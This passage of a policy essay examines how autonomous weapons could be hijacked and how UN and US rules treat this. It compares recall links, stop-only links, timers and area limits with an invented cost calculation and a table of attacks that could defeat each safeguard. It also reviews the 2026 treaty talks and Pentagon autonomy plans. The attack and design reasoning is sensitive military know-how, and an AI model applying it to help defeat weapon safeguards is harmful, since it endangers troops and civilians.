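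The main draft later omitted the subject. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's provisional draft of 18 December 2025, doesn't mention hacking, spoofing or cybersecurity. It does prohibit using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. A lawyer could argue that this rules out a weapon with a known security hole that would let an enemy change its targets. The argument is much weaker if the owner doesn't know about the hole.

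Under another passage of the draft, states should ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission "without human intervention". This wording is evidently meant for machines that learn during a mission. But a hacker who redraws the weapon's permitted area is also a human intervening, so the passage would cover hacking only if it required "authorised human intervention".

The gap may exist partly because different diplomats handle autonomous weapons and cyber security. Vignard found in 2017 that the UN groups on the two subjects had almost no members in common.

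The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In the last session, the chair put on record that the group's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Because an intruder can use any ability the weapon has, this is a better test for hacking than the American one, which exempts weapons from senior review based on how they are intended to work.

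According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said in the same session that the agreed text creates no new legal obligations and doesn't require anyone to share source code or training data. Other countries could hardly check a weapon's security without seeing its code. But a government that showed its code to rivals would help them look for security holes, so inspections would be difficult even under a binding treaty.

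There won't be a binding treaty on autonomous weapons soon. At a conference in Geneva that ended early on 21 November, more than 100 states wanted to start work on one. The Guardian reported that Russia dragged out the talks and that the United States also opposed binding rules. The CCW decides by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block the proposal. Its members instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A binding protocol would still apply only to the states that joined it.

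Existing humanitarian law binds states, and it applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. A government that launched a weapon it knew it could not control might be breaking that law. Other states would usually find out only after an attack, when the government could blame a hijacker.

### A link that can only stop a weapon

A radio link may let the owner stop a hijacked weapon, but an attacker can use the same link. Without a link, nobody can command the weapon by radio, including its owner. The American directive says the Pentagon will be able to deactivate deployed AI that behaves in unintended ways. The UN draft says states should be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" build it to destroy or disable itself. The "and/or" lets each government decide whether its weapons need a link.

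A calculation with invented figures shows what the decision depends on. Suppose a fleet without a recall link would attack its own side in 1 percent of operations, because of a fault or tampering before launch. A link would stop 80 percent of those attacks, but an enemy would break into it in 2 percent of operations. A disabled fleet counts as 1 unit of harm, and a fleet's attack on its own side counts as 10.

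Without a link, the average harm is 0.10 units per operation (1 percent of 10). A link that can give any order cuts this to 0.02 but adds 0.20, because an enemy who breaks in can order an attack. The total is 0.22, more than twice the harm without a link. A link that can only stop the weapons also cuts the 0.10 to 0.02, but it adds only 0.02 because an intruder can do no more than disable them, for a total of 0.04.

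The result changes if the weapons are defending a city from missiles and a disabled fleet is as harmful as a hijacked one. The stop-only link then also scores 0.22, so the owner would be better off without it. The link is also useless if the enemy can jam the stop signal.

A weapon could instead require a new signed permission every few minutes and stop if none arrived. Jamming could not then keep a hijacked weapon running, but it would also stop all the weapons that had not been hijacked. Few such drones would reach their targets through the jamming in Ukraine.

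A stop-only link can also be very simple. The drone could store the result of putting a secret code through a one-way function, and stop when it receives a code that gives the same result. Anyone who took the drone apart would find the result but could not work out the code from it. The receiving program would do only one thing, so engineers might be able to prove it correct. But once the owner has sent a code, anyone who recorded it can stop every other drone that uses it, so each drone or small group needs its own code.

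The owner must also decide what "stop" means for an aircraft. Cutting the motor over a city could kill people below. A drone that disarms itself and lands gives the enemy an intact computer to study. Self-destruction prevents that, but an intruder might trigger it while the drone is still near its crew.

### Limits set before launch

Limits on how long and where a weapon can operate work without a communications link. Both texts call for them, and the UN draft adds a limit on the number of attacks. These limits directly reduce what Scharre calls a weapon's damage potential.

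A timer is probably the hardest limit to defeat in flight, because it can run on the drone's own clock without a radio signal. It also limits how far the drone can go, even when its position reading is false. A drone that flies at 120 kilometres an hour can get about 30 kilometres from its launch site in 15 minutes, or a little further with the wind behind it. If the timer allows an hour, the drone can get 120 kilometres away, and the area it can reach is 16 times as large.

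However, a timer does little to protect the owner's troops, who are usually closer to the launch site than the enemy. An area limit can protect them, but only while the drone measures its position correctly. A short timer also rules out weapons like the Harpy, which need hours to search.

The table compares these safeguards. Its entries are inferences from how each one works.

| Safeguard | How it helps against a hijacked weapon | How an attacker could abuse or defeat it |
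|---|---|---|
| Link that can give any order | The owner can stop or redirect the weapon | Send orders with a stolen key, or jam the link |
| Link that can only stop the weapon | The owner can stop it | Stop it with a stolen code, or jam the stop signal |
| Permission renewed in flight | The weapon stops when the owner withholds permission | Stop healthy weapons by jamming |
| Timer | The weapon can't fly or attack for long | Change the setting before launch |
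| Permitted area | The weapon keeps away from friendly troops | Send a false position, or change the map before launch |
| Self-disabling when it detects tampering | The weapon stops without an order | Imitate tampering to disable it, or avoid detection |

Makers could partly protect the timer from a hacker who has broken into the ground station by setting a maximum flight time in a part of the drone that the station can't alter. That would make sense for a cheap drone with one kind of mission, but an army might find it too inflexible for an expensive one.

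### Whether to keep a person in the decision

Some governments now want to require human approval for fewer attacks. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, states that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine also states that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. British officials are considering dropping the requirement that humans choose targets, and one argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", according to Semafor.

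Security is another argument for this. If a person must approve each attack during the flight, the weapon needs a communications link, which an enemy can jam or break into.

Opponents of autonomous weapons mostly object on legal and moral grounds. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, warns of unlawful killings for which nobody is held accountable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Requiring human approval also limits the damage from a hijacking, as long as the intruder doesn't control what the person sees.

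The Pentagon's plans could also weaken the checks made before a weapon is used. On 30 September Defense Secretary Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 and try out a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A Senate bill would create a similar command with authority over its own operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The project's leaders have since set near-term deadlines for the new command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Faster testing could get repairs to troops sooner, but a command in charge of testing its own weapons would have a reason to pass them.

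The argument from speed is strongest for weapons that shoot down incoming missiles, because their crews may have only seconds to react. It is much weaker for a drone that flies for an hour to reach a fixed target. Its crew has time to choose the target before launch, so the drone needs no link to receive that decision in flight.
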